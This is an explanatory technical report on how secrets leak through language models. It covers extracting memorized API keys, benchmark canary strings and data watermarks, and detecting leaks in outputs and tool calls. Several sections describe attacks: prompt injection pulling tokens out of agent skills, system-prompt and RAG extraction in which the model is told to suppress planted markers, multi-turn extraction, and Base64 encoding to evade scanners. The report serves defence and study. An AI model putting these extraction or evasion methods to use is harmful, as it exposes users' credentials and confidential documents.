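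Many commercial services show users only the model's text, not its probabilities. To work around this, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues trained a local model to imitate a closed model's answers in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (2026). They could then see the local model's probabilities and search it for keys without sending more requests to the closed model.

To test this method, the researchers created 500 working keys, 100 from each of five companies, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them. They then fine-tuned three open models on code containing the keys and attacked them as if they were closed. Greedy decoding, which takes the model's most likely token at each step, recovered an average of 28, 30 and 44 of each company's 100 keys from the three models. The new method recovered 35, 35 and 49.

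The paper reports a maximum improvement over earlier methods of 57.1% in its introduction but 25.0% in its conclusion. The lower figure is the better summary because it matches the rise from 28 to 35 keys. None of the comparisons in the main results gives 57.1%, and the largest gain for a single type of key is 66.7%, from three keys to five. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on these keys, the experiment provides little evidence about how many keys commercial models have memorized.

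Zhao and colleagues then tested three deployed models. They report that Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two DeepSeek keys. Each key matched one that was public on GitHub. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models reveal keys.

A key with a public match may not be live. The researchers did not try to log in, for ethical reasons, and the owners may have revoked the keys long ago. Some matches could also be documentation examples, like the two Stripe keys. Others could have arisen because a developer published code containing a key that a model had invented, or because a deployed system found the key through a web search. Memorization still seems the most likely explanation for most of the six, and some of the keys may still work, as did many that Truffle Security found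 in public code.

### Why some types of key come out more easily

Recovery varied greatly between types of key. The table shows the average number of keys, out of 100, that greedy decoding recovered from each of Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models across altered versions of the surrounding code. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to models from many companies.

| Type of key | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
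|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 55 | 51 | 59 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 37 | 48 |
| OpenRouter | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Stripe (test) | 3 | 16 | 56 |

Length is one possible cause, because a single wrong token makes the whole key wrong. A model that gets each token right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of completing a 20-token key correctly, but only a 13% chance for a 100-token key. In Zhao and colleagues' timing tests, Google keys took the least time to generate and OpenAI keys the most, which suggests that OpenAI's keys had the most tokens. Except for Stripe's keys, the longer a key took to generate, the less often the models recovered it.

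A secret's structure could also affect how easily a model learns it. A fixed prefix is easy to learn, and a small alphabet leaves fewer possibilities for each character. The models may also have learned some formats better than others before the experiment. Nie and colleagues found Google API keys in 15,123 of the 25,353 public files they collected, far more than any other type of secret.

The results for the Stripe keys don't have a simple explanation. LLaMA-3-8B output 56 of them and DeepSeek-Coder-7B only three, although the keys were the same. In Nie and colleagues' study, models output Stripe test keys more often than any other type, which the researchers attribute to the keys' short, simple format. Another reason may be that programmers copy keys from Stripe's documentation. Those keys probably appear in many programs, and five of the six tools in Huang and colleagues' study produced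 the same one. Zhao and colleagues' keys were new, so the models could not have seen earlier copies.

Zhao and colleagues did not isolate any of these causes. A canary experiment could do so by planting each key the same number of times and varying only the keys' length or only their alphabet. Until someone runs such an experiment, issuers have little reason to make their keys longer to keep models from memorizing them.

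### How a known format helps an outsider

Zhao and colleagues discard any candidate with the wrong prefix, characters or length for its type, but many of the remaining candidates are well formed but fake. In one of their comparisons, only 6.2% of the candidates that passed the basic filters were real. Further tests for low entropy and repetition raised this to 6.9% without discarding any of the 170 real keys.

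A thief with 1,000 such candidates would have about 69 real keys and 931 invented ones. The thief would have to try them all on the service to find the real ones, and the issuer could notice hundreds of failed logins. A checksum like GitHub's would let the thief discard practically all of the invented keys first and try only the 69 or so that remain, which the issuer is less likely to notice.

The same checksum lets an honest tester count memorized keys without logging in to anyone's account. It would also identify revoked keys that have disappeared from GitHub. In a further test, Nie and colleagues got 101 plausible GitHub tokens from the five models but could not confirm that any were real. They did not check the tokens' checksums, which would have shown whether the models had invented all 101 or had memorized some that were no longer public.

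A format can also guide the search itself. Nie and colleagues let the models choose only characters that the type of key allows. Their method found 1,076 real keys with this restriction and 514 without it. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the format, because adding the restriction to an ordinary search without the classifier raised the count only from 845 to 907.

Keeping the format secret would not protect an issuer for long. Most of the companies in Huang and colleagues' study had not published their patterns, so the researchers generated ten keys from each service and worked out the patterns by hand. Leaving out the checksum would make a thief's work harder, but scanners would raise more false alarms.

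## Marking documents and datasets that have no fixed format

A contract, a set of test questions or a memo about a merger has no prefix or checksum for a scanner to find, so its owner has to add a mark before sharing it. Some marks are meant to keep a document out of developers' training data, some leave a trace that a statistical test can find in a trained model, and some identify the recipient whose copy leaked.

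### The canary string in BIG-bench

A benchmark is a set of questions for measuring what models can do, and it stops being a good measure once a model has trained on the answers. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, includes a canary string in each task for this reason. The string contains a GUID (another name for a UUID), and people assembling a training corpus are meant to search for it and drop every document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks use strings that include the BIG-bench one, so a filter that looks only for the BIG-bench string removes them too.

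A canary string works only if benchmark authors include one and developers act on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, four benchmarks used in leaderboards, have no such string. In the system card (technical report) for its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes dropping documents that contained the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. Google instead searches for the text of the benchmarks. A commenter under *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, who reports direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models, considers Google's method stronger because it catches a question even when the string is missing. The post objects that Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of. Each method misses documents that the other catches, so developers should use both.

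### What it shows when a model recites the string

A GUID is too random to guess, so a model that produces one correctly without searching the web has almost certainly seen it in training. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could all recite the BIG-bench string. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 Pro could too, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* later reported the same of Claude Opus 4.5. Google and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

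*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but the model's recitation of the string doesn't show this on its own. The string can also appear in ordinary posts, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* points out, and a model could learn it there without seeing any test questions. Google's method would lead to this result even if it worked perfectly, because it removes the questions but keeps posts that contain only the string.

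Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, since Anthropic did filter on the string. Perhaps the filter searched for the complete warning that BIG-bench prints, so it missed posts that quote only the identifier.

A model's failure to recite the string doesn't prove that its training data is clean either. The developer may have removed the string but kept copies of the questions, or the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorize it. Still, if a model does recite the string, developers can take that as a reason to distrust its score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports secondhand that OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its GPT-4 results because the model had memorized the string.

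*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, tries to detect whether its unpublished questions have leaked. Its maintainers put a string in their public repository and attached the same string to every unpublished question. They reason that if a model produces the string even though its developers never had access to the repository, the unpublished questions must have leaked. But the paper prints the string too, so a model could have learned it there. Attaching a different, never-published string to the unpublished questions would distinguish the two cases.

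The maintainers also accept near matches, because a model may change or drop a character. They compute

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the string).

The string has 28 characters, but the first 22 only spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A model that has learned the name but not the last six characters can still score at least 22/28, or 0.79. The threshold for a match therefore has to be well above 0.79.

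### Copies without the string

People who copy a question into a blog post rarely copy the canary string with it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) lists papers, blog posts and GitHub issues as places where benchmark answers leak onto the web. A program that extracts only the questions and answers from a benchmark file also omits the string.

Anthropic's other filters for Claude Opus 4.5 did not need the string. One dropped a document if more than 40% of its runs of 20 consecutive tokens overlapped with a benchmark. This catches a copy with a few changes but not a thorough rewording, because changing every twentieth token is enough to break every run.

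Anthropic still found rephrased questions from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, in Claude Opus 4.5's training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one AIME problem, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 237, although the numbers in its working add up to 60,671. Anthropic now suggests that authors attach canary strings to their benchmarks and that users attach them to any model answers they publish.

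Rewording a question removes the mark but keeps most of what a model can learn from it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. It also notes that outsiders cannot rule out overlap between a closed model's training data and a test, so the accurate entry in a report is often "unknown".

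A benchmark's authors can prepare a check that does not depend on any string. *Excess Separability* recommends holding back a randomly chosen share of the questions before publication. Suppose the authors publish 900 questions and hold back 100, and a model answers 80% of the published questions correctly but only 60% of the others. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 20 points. The test needs only the model's answers, but to run it the authors have to send the held-back questions to the model's provider, which could keep them.

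### A rank test with 1,000 markers

For documents that contain no questions, an owner can plant something for a model to memorize. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposes a method that works even if the developer ignores canary strings. In a simple version, the owner generates 1,000 random sequences of characters, picks one at random, adds it to every document before publication, and keeps the other 999 secret.

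Later, the owner computes the suspect model's loss on each sequence. The loss is low when a sequence does not surprise the model. If the published sequence has the lowest loss of all 1,000, the *p*-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. In general, if it has the *r*-th lowest loss among *N* sequences,

p = r / N.

(In the terms of the canary tests described earlier, first place among 1,000 is an exposure of about 10 bits.)

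The random draw makes this valid. Suppose the model never saw the documents. One of the sequences still has the lowest loss, say number 417, perhaps because it resembles a common abbreviation. The owner's draw had no influence on this model, so the probability that the owner drew number 417 is 1 in 1,000. This holds however the model works and however its losses are distributed.

The test fails if the owner picks the published sequence by taste, or writes it by hand and lets a program generate the other 999, because a model could then assign the published one a higher probability even if it had not been trained on the documents. To convince a court, the owner should be able to prove that the draw took place before publication, for example by depositing the list and the result with a third party. The owner also has to report every test, because among 50 models that were not trained on the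 documents, the chance that at least one ranks the published sequence first is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

The test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a given text, which many commercial services do not show. Wei and colleagues note that users may still be able to obtain them, with extra steps, from some services that restrict access.

A significant result shows that the model trained on text containing the sequence. It does not show where the developer got the text, which may have come from someone else's copy. It also does not show which of the marked documents the developer used, because they all contain the same sequence.

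### How often a mark has to occur

A model also has to memorize the mark, which usually takes many copies. Wei and colleagues trained small models on marked documents. They then tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Because hashes are nearly random, the researchers could compare BLOOM's loss on a real hash with its loss on random strings of the same length.

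Some mapmakers invented streets, and some dictionary editors invented words, to expose copies of their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted one unusual sentence into each of thousands of books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

| Mark | Parameters | Training text | Occurrences | Result |
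|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence, 80 tokens | 410 million | Up to 12 billion tokens | Once in each of 256 documents | Strong, even with the most training text |
| Hashes in forum posts | 176 billion | About 366 billion tokens | More than 90 | Reliable detection with under 5% false alarms |
| Trap, 25 or 50 tokens | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion tokens | 100 in one book | Not detectable |
| Trap, 100 tokens | 1.3 billion | 3 trillion tokens | 1,000 in one book | AUC 0.748 |

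The AUC is the probability that a trap from the training data scores as more familiar to the model than a similar trap that wasn't in the data. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 means that a test with a 5% false alarm rate finds only about a quarter of the traps. This also takes a lot of added text, because 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap are as long as the average book in the study.

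CroissantLLM was trained on each book twice, so each of the most frequent traps appeared about once in every 1.5 billion tokens of its training data. A hash with 90 occurrences in BLOOM's training data appeared only once in every 4 billion tokens, yet it was easier to detect, most likely because BLOOM has 135 times as many parameters. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize marks better. As they added other training text, the mark weakened in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

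Putting all the copies in one book may also have weakened the traps. Two of the hashes in BLOOM's data left only a weak trace despite occurring many times, because most of the occurrences were in the same document. Owners should therefore spread a mark across many documents, although Wei and colleagues saw little gain beyond 200 documents. A longer mark also helps, because averaging over more tokens reduces the random variation between sequences. Some of the 128-character hashes were very easy to detect, one after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 to leave a strong trace.

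These counts are only a guide, because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that memorization also depends on how and when a model sees a secret. But these tests are very unlikely to detect a single confidential memo that enters a training corpus once. A publisher with thousands of articles has a much better chance of detecting that a model was trained on them.

### Marks that survive cleaning

Developers who remove repeated passages from their training data may remove traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying a trap slightly from copy to copy so that exact matching misses it. This reduces memorization only slightly, since near-copies contribute almost as much to it as exact ones. On a web page, the owner can hide the traps from readers while leaving them in the text that a crawler collects. A developer who looks specifically for traps could still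 remove them.

Wei and colleagues also tried a mark that readers cannot see, replacing ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one. A list of 28 possible replacements gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, versions of a text. But the lookalikes make the text harder to search, and a program that converts them back erases the mark.

An invented fact can also serve as a mark. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) describes planting made-up facts in natural language, which are harder for data filters to detect than a repeated string. The owner checks for them by asking the model questions, so the method works with services that return only text. To get a *p*-value, the owner can again make a random choice, for example by drawing an invented person's birthplace from 1,000 towns. A model that was not trained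 on the text then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right town when asked once, whichever towns it tends to name. The owner must be willing to publish something false.

### Watermarked rewordings

The wording of a text can serve as the mark. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms, which makes the sentence easier to detect in a model trained on it. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the whole text several times.

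In each rewriting, the program uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before the model chooses each new word. It slightly raises the scores of the green words, so the model chooses them more often. Different keys produce different wordings of the same content. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others.

To test a model, the owner measures how surprising it finds each version of each document. For document *i*, the difference is

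dᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a negative difference means that the model finds the published version less surprising. The owner then computes

t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of documents. A strongly negative *t* is evidence of training.

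A small preference can become clear evidence over many documents. Suppose the owner of 600 test questions publishes one wording of each, keeps another private, and checks which one a model prefers. A model that never saw the questions should prefer the published wording about 300 times, with a standard deviation of about 12. If it does so 340 times, the *p*-value is about 0.0005, even though it preferred the private wording for the other 260 questions.

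Rastogi and colleagues rewrote four benchmarks and mixed them into 6.7 billion tokens of other text, with each question appearing only once. They then continued training Pythia, an existing model with a billion parameters, on this mixture. The *p*-values ranged from 0.0007 for MMLU down to 0.0000066 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the rewordings had no green lists, the *p*-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.0014. A smaller set of 600 questions was enough for a *p*-value of around 0.001.

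The researchers also checked for false alarms by testing a Pythia model that had not seen the benchmarks, and by testing the further-trained model on other questions that they had rewritten with the same keys. None of the 12 results was significant, though the lowest *p*-value was 0.07. The method's performance is less certain when a text appears early in the training of a new model, because the researchers continued the training of an existing one.

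Comparing a person's original text with a machine's rewording would not be a fair test, because a simple classifier could tell the two apart in most of the datasets and language models tend to favor machine-written text. The owner therefore has to publish one of the rewordings and accept the changes to the text. Rewording did little harm to benchmarks. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, the model Gemma-2 2B scored 52.7% on the original questions and 51.9% on the reworded ones. Replacing letters with lookalikes lowered its score to 23.6%. When Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers about reworded abstracts of their own papers, 28 of the 40 abstracts were acceptable as they stood, and 12 needed edits. A lawyer would probably be less tolerant of changes to a contract.

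### A different wording for each recipient

A company can give each recipient of a memo a slightly different text so that it can tell whose copy leaked. If the memo has ten places where either of two words fits equally well, such as "begin" or "start", the company can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different copies.

The company numbers the copies from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary. Copy 613 is 1001100101, so its recipient gets the second word at places 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10, and the first word everywhere else. If the complete memo turns up in a chatbot's answer, the company reads off the ten words and looks up the number. A company could also give each of its AI agents its own copy of a document to find out which one passed it on.

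If a quotation contains only four of the ten places, the company can narrow the source down to 1,024 / 2⁴ = 64 copies. Even a match to a single copy doesn't show how the text got out. The recipient may have leaked it deliberately, pasted it into a chatbot or lost a laptop.

This simple scheme can easily implicate the wrong person. All 1,024 combinations are in use, so changing "begin" to "start" turns one recipient's copy into another's. Using more places than necessary prevents this. With 30 places and a random combination for each of 1,000 recipients, two copies differ in 15 places on average, so the true source is still by far the closest match after one word is changed.

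Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the copies differ and mix the two versions. If the document is marked in ten places, they will find five differences on average. They can't see the other five marks, where their copies agree, and those marks still narrow the source to about 32 copies, including both of theirs.

### What a paraphrase leaves of the mark

Suppose someone asks a model to paraphrase the memo, and the model replaces five of the ten marked words with other wording. The remaining five leave 32 possible sources. If the memo had 30 marked words and half were replaced, 15 would remain, and the probability that any of the 999 innocent recipients matched all of them would be about 3%.

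Swapping one of the two words for the other is worse, because the company can't see the change. If the model picks between them at random half the time, each place has a 75% chance of still being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the simple scheme points to the wrong copy. A short summary may contain none of the marked places, and then marking more places in the document doesn't help.

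If a model was trained on a leaked copy, the company could run a rank test on all the recipients' versions to see which one the model assigns the highest probability. But one copy of one memo would rarely affect the model enough for the test to detect, which is also why the copyright traps had to be repeated so many times.

Differences in content survive a paraphrase better than differences in wording. One copy of a memo could put the next meeting at 2:10 and another at 2:15, and a summary that mentions the meeting would probably keep the time. This works for incidental details that nobody relies on. It is seldom possible in a contract, because a different date or amount changes what the parties have agreed.

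## Checking model outputs and tool calls, and what encoding and paraphrase hide

While a model is in use, a defender can search for credentials and planted markers in the text entering the context window, in the model's answers, in its tool calls and in the logs.

| Where the check sits | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | A user pasting a key into a chatbot | Keys that an agent reads from files by itself |
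| Tool result, before the model receives it | A script's printed output carrying a key into the context window | Keys that are already in the model's instructions |
| Answer | The model quoting a key to the user | Keys that leave through a tool call |
| Tool call, before software carries it out | The agent sending a key to an outside server | Keys in a form that the check does not recognize |
| Log | Nothing, but it can reveal a leak afterwards | The leak itself |

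According to *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*, coding agents have been able to use GitHub's secret scanning as a tool since March 2026, through a Model Context Protocol server.

At any of these points, the program can compare the text with credential patterns, the exact values of known secrets, or a random marker. To compare exact values, it needs a list of the company's secrets, and that list can itself leak. Storing hashes of the secrets is safer, though a thief could still recover weak passwords by guessing.

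### Credentials in printed output

Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills shows why tool results need their own check. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026, and used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow them to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the material it processed, which left 1,427 suspicious skills. Three reviewers judged 437 careless, 83 malicious and 907 harmless.

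The 520 affected skills had 1,708 problems in total, 59% of which were printed or logged credentials. One skill for Google's office software printed an access token and the refresh token that a program uses to get new access tokens. The agent's framework copied both into the context window, and the researchers confirmed that a prompt injection could extract them from there.

Chen and colleagues' test results suggest that fewer skills leak credentials in normal use than the 466 of 520 they report. Only 283 skills leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one, and were counted as affected because they leaked under attack.

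A skill also contains plain-language instructions for the model. In 397 of the affected skills, the leak came from the instructions and the code together. For example, the agent might follow an instruction to pass the user's key to a function that quietly forwards it to someone else. The leak came from the code alone in 107 skills and from the instructions alone in 16, so a code scanner would have missed those 16.

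Chen and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks remove recognizable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. This would address the most common problem without anyone having to fix thousands of scripts. It would miss passwords with no recognizable format, and it would not stop the model from following instructions to reveal a key it already has. The study covers a single marketplace, and it probably undercounts the leaks there because its code analysis did not follow credentials from one variable to another.

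### Markers in instructions and documents

A system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. To detect when the model reveals the prompt, the company can add a random word to it and search the model's answers for that word.

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two open-source tools that do this, Vigil and Rebuff. They built an assistant that answers questions about documents and collected 11,000 requests that reliably made it reveal its system prompt. In their default form, the tools' marker checks detected none of these leaks, because the model did not treat the marker as part of its instructions and left it out when repeating them. A marker is therefore likely to work better inside a sentence of the instructions than as a separate label in front of them.

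*AgentFairBench* sets its similarity threshold at 0.85 to catch markers that a model reproduces with small mistakes. This allows for about four wrong characters, but it does not catch an encoded marker, because encoding changes nearly every character.

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages in a private collection of documents and adds them to the model's context window. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, put random markers into these passages. The markers have no bearing on the user's question, so they should never appear in an answer. Because users usually receive an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it, the program that checks for markers holds back each piece until it has checked it together with the next one. This also catches a marker split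 across two pieces, as long as the pieces are at least as long as the marker.

An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to leave them out. To detect this, Xie and colleagues run a second version of the request in parallel that also asks the model to print the marker. If the marker is missing from the second output, the user's request is probably suppressing it, and the program raises an alarm. The researchers report that attackers recovered substantially less of the documents than under earlier defences. The second run requires extra computation. Because the method is designed to detect attempts to copy passages, a user who asks an ordinary question and receives a confidential fact in the answer may not trigger either check.

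### Why a pattern misses an encoded key

Base64 turns every three characters into four characters from a different alphabet. The dummy key `skylark_live_9fK2vQ7xTb41LmZ8cRw3Hy` becomes

`c2t5bGFya19saXZlXzlmSzJ2UTd4VGI0MUxtWjhjUnczSHk=`

A rule that searches for `skylark_live_` finds nothing here, and it never could, because standard Base64 does not contain the underscore.

The scanner could instead search for the encoded prefix, `c2t5bGFya19saXZl`, but this works only if the key starts at the beginning of a group of three characters. With a quotation mark in front of the key, the groups shift and the encoded text begins `InNreWxhcmtfbGl2`.

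Leon's *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data* has an example of the same thing. Amazon's access keys start with `AKIA`, which Leon gives as `QUtJQ` in Base64. A search for `QUtJQ` on GitHub returned over 4,000 results, including live keys. But Leon also prints an encoded file with an Amazon key in which `QUtJQ` does not appear, because the text before the key shifts how Base64 groups the key's bytes. The search would therefore have missed many encoded keys.

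Decoding the text first is more reliable. TruffleHog finds every string that could be Base64, decodes it and applies its usual rules to the result, where `skylark_live_` is visible again. If the key has a checksum, the checksum also confirms that the scanner has recovered the whole key correctly.

### Which encodings scanners decode

TruffleHog decodes Base64, UTF-16 (a way of storing text that is common on Windows) and escaped Unicode, which writes each character as a numeric code. Since February 2026 it has also decoded its own output, to a default depth of five, so it can find a key inside several layers of encoding. Truffle Security's release notes, *2026 February* (2026), report that this adds less than 5% to scanning time.

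Gitleaks can decode Base64, hexadecimal and percent-encoding, which is common in web addresses, but only if the user turns decoding on. It ignores Base64 strings shorter than 16 characters and hexadecimal strings shorter than 32. For example, it could decode the password "sunshine2026" from Base64, where it is 16 characters long, but not from hexadecimal, where it is 24. Betterleaks handles double and triple encoding by default, according to Rice in *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks*. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* describes a detector that searches decoded text for random-looking strings, even those without a known prefix.

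GitHub's secret scanning detects only some types of credential when they are encoded in Base64. GitHub (2025) started in February 2025 with four types of its own tokens. *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (GitHub, 2025) announced 21 more types in October, which GitHub blocks by default. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* currently lists 532 patterns and shows Base64 support for only some of them. For example, the support covers Anthropic's ordinary API keys but not its administrator keys. The list shows no support for Alibaba's keys, although the October announcement included Alibaba's key secrets. GitHub's documentation for the older self-hosted version 3.15 lists no Base64 support for any pattern. A company that depends on this protection should test it with a dummy key of each type it uses.

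### Why decoding cannot catch everything

The small open-source scanner keyhog has a much longer list of decoders, including ones for reversed text and shifted alphabets, but it stops decoding at a maximum depth or when it runs out of time. If ten decoders could each process any text, applying them in every possible sequence up to five layers deep, with repeats allowed, would produce 111,110 versions of each text. Real scanners avoid most of this work by trying a decoder only on text that looks suitable for it.

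More decoders would not fully solve the problem, because people can always invent another transformation. They can also encrypt a secret, which the scanner cannot recover without the decryption key. A defender who already knows the secret can search directly for its encoded forms, but only those the defender has thought of.

A key can also escape detection when it is broken up. Chat and wiki software often stores text with formatting tags or invisible characters, which may end up in the middle of a key. In March 2026, Truffle Security gave the paid version of TruffleHog a decoder that removes them (*TruffleHog Release Notes*, 2026). If the parts are in separate messages, a check that reads one message at a time never has the complete key. A check that stores the whole conversation could join the parts, but would first have to work out which ones belong together.

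A trained classifier can still recognize some disguised secrets. De Bourcy and colleagues tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on private data in unusual formats. It found 63% of the items with odd spacing, 67% of those with digits written as words, and 69% of those in a phonetic alphabet, which uses "charlie" for the letter C. It found 86% of the items in simple sentences that named the type of data and then gave it in its normal format. These results combine personal data with secrets, so the rates for secrets alone may be quite different. In the phonetic texts, only 27% of what the filter marked was correct, partly because it mistook words such as "oscar" for people's names.

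### Random keys and confidential facts

A thief has to be able to restore a disguised random key exactly. If the thief can try 1,000 Skylark keys before the service blocks further attempts, the thief can guess about 10 of the key's 131 bits. The model's output has to convey the other 121, so it can encode the key, split it up or spell it out, but a paraphrase that loses those bits is useless to the thief.

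A confidential fact can take far less information to leak. If someone asks a model whether the merger described in a memo will go ahead, the answer "yes" reveals it in a single bit, without repeating any of the memo's words. A scanner may have no string to find, even if it decodes the output perfectly.

Comparing the meaning of the answer with the memo does not solve this. As Xie and colleagues point out, an assistant's permitted answers draw on the same documents as its leaks, so both can be equally similar to the source. An answer is a leak if the user is not allowed to have the information, and the answer alone does not show that. The company therefore has to check the user's permissions before it retrieves the document. Xie and colleagues advise against using these systems at all for the most sensitive material, such as secret manufacturing processes.

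Like facts, passwords made of ordinary words can leak through hints. Someone might guess "sunshine2026" from a hint about good weather and the current year.

### Detecting a leak before the model answers

While a model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, to recognize when a request is steering a model towards the credentials in its context window. The probe uses activations from the last quarter of the model's layers, taken just before the model starts to answer. It calculates a score based on how far they are from their usual values on harmless prompts. An attacker cannot hide from the probe by having the model encode its answer, because the probe does not use the answer.

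The researchers compared the probe with checks on the finished text, using the open model Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact substring match | 0.51 | 8% |
| Approximate match | 0.62 | 11% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.73 | 18% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.79 | 9% |
| Activation probe | 0.990 | 1.5% |

In a separate test, the probe stayed accurate on encodings, fragments, paraphrases and other disguises that were not in its training data, while the text checks performed worse on several of them.

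These figures probably overstate how well the probe would work in practice. An F1 of 0.990 requires a recall of at least 98%, but the probe on its own detected only 88% of attacks in a second test on a mixture of public attacks. It may also have learned partly to recognize the wording of typical attacks, although Chauhan and Revankar tried to keep attacks based on the same template from appearing in both the training and test sets. They also knew where the credentials were in the context window, and they did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

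Even a false alarm rate of 1.5% can be too high. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the probe would raise about 150 false alarms for every real attack. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that use a commercial model through an API normally do not have.

The second test also included a text check for planted credentials, which raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of the attacks. It misses attacks that disguise a planted credential or reveal only the real one. Adding a filter on incoming text raised detection to 82%, but the combination flagged 15% of harmless prompts. Chauhan and Revankar's complete system, which combines the probe, the planted credentials and a score for the whole conversation, detected 94% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. Without the probe, it detected 71%.

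### Leaks spread over many messages

To test the conversation score, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. In each one, four to eight turns were attempts to extract a little of the secret. Exact matching caught none of the conversations, the check for planted credentials caught 6%, and Llama Guard caught 12% when run on each turn separately. The conversation score caught 90%, typically around the ninth turn, and blocked nothing by mistake.

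To calculate the score, a trained model receives each answer together with the real secret context and 16 false ones. It then estimates which of the 17 contexts the answer is based on. If it assigns the real context a probability of *p*, the turn scores

log₂ 17 + log₂ p

bits. If the answer reveals nothing, all 17 contexts are equally likely, so *p* is 1/17 and the score is 0. If *p* is 1/2, the score is 3.1 bits. Complete certainty gives 4.1 bits, the maximum for one turn. The program adds up the scores and blocks the answer when the total reaches 10.

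Ten bits is less than two characters of the Skylark key, so in principle the program stops a slow leak early. But the score is only an estimate, and an answer can reveal more than the score indicates. The total also cannot reach 10 before the third turn, so a different check has to catch a model that outputs the whole key at once. In the five conversations that the score missed, the attempts came early and the conversation ended before the total was high enough. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the program tracks users across conversations.

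The test is too small to give a precise detection rate. For conversations like these, the true rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. Real attackers may also behave quite differently from the artificial ones in the test.

### Checking tool calls and keeping keys out of the context window

Chauhan and Revankar's system does not cover credentials in tool calls, which they consider a "severe structural blind spot" because agents often use credentials there. They recommend applying the same checks to the full text of each call before it runs.

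Unlike an answer to a user, a tool call may legitimately contain a key. For example, an agent has to send the Skylark key to Skylark to fetch a forecast. The check therefore has to allow the key in requests to Skylark's server and block it everywhere else. It should also decode the call's contents before looking for the key, since an agent may encode data for ordinary reasons.

This becomes much simpler if the model never receives the key. The model can write a call that only names the service, and the software that carries out the call can insert the key. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype does this by keeping the real credentials in the software that runs the tools and putting only planted ones in the context window. A prompt injection then cannot make the model reveal the real key in any encoding, because the model does not have it. The destination check also becomes stricter, because no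 call the model writes should contain a real key.

The defender still has to filter tool results, because a script that prints its settings can bring the key back into the context window. An attacker can also make the agent misuse a key that the model never sees, for example by ordering thousands of forecasts at the customer's expense, so the company has to limit what each key allows the agent to do.

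A defender can add honeytokens beside any keys that must be in the context window, so that detection does not depend only on recognizing a leak in the text.

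## Planting decoy credentials to catch AI agents

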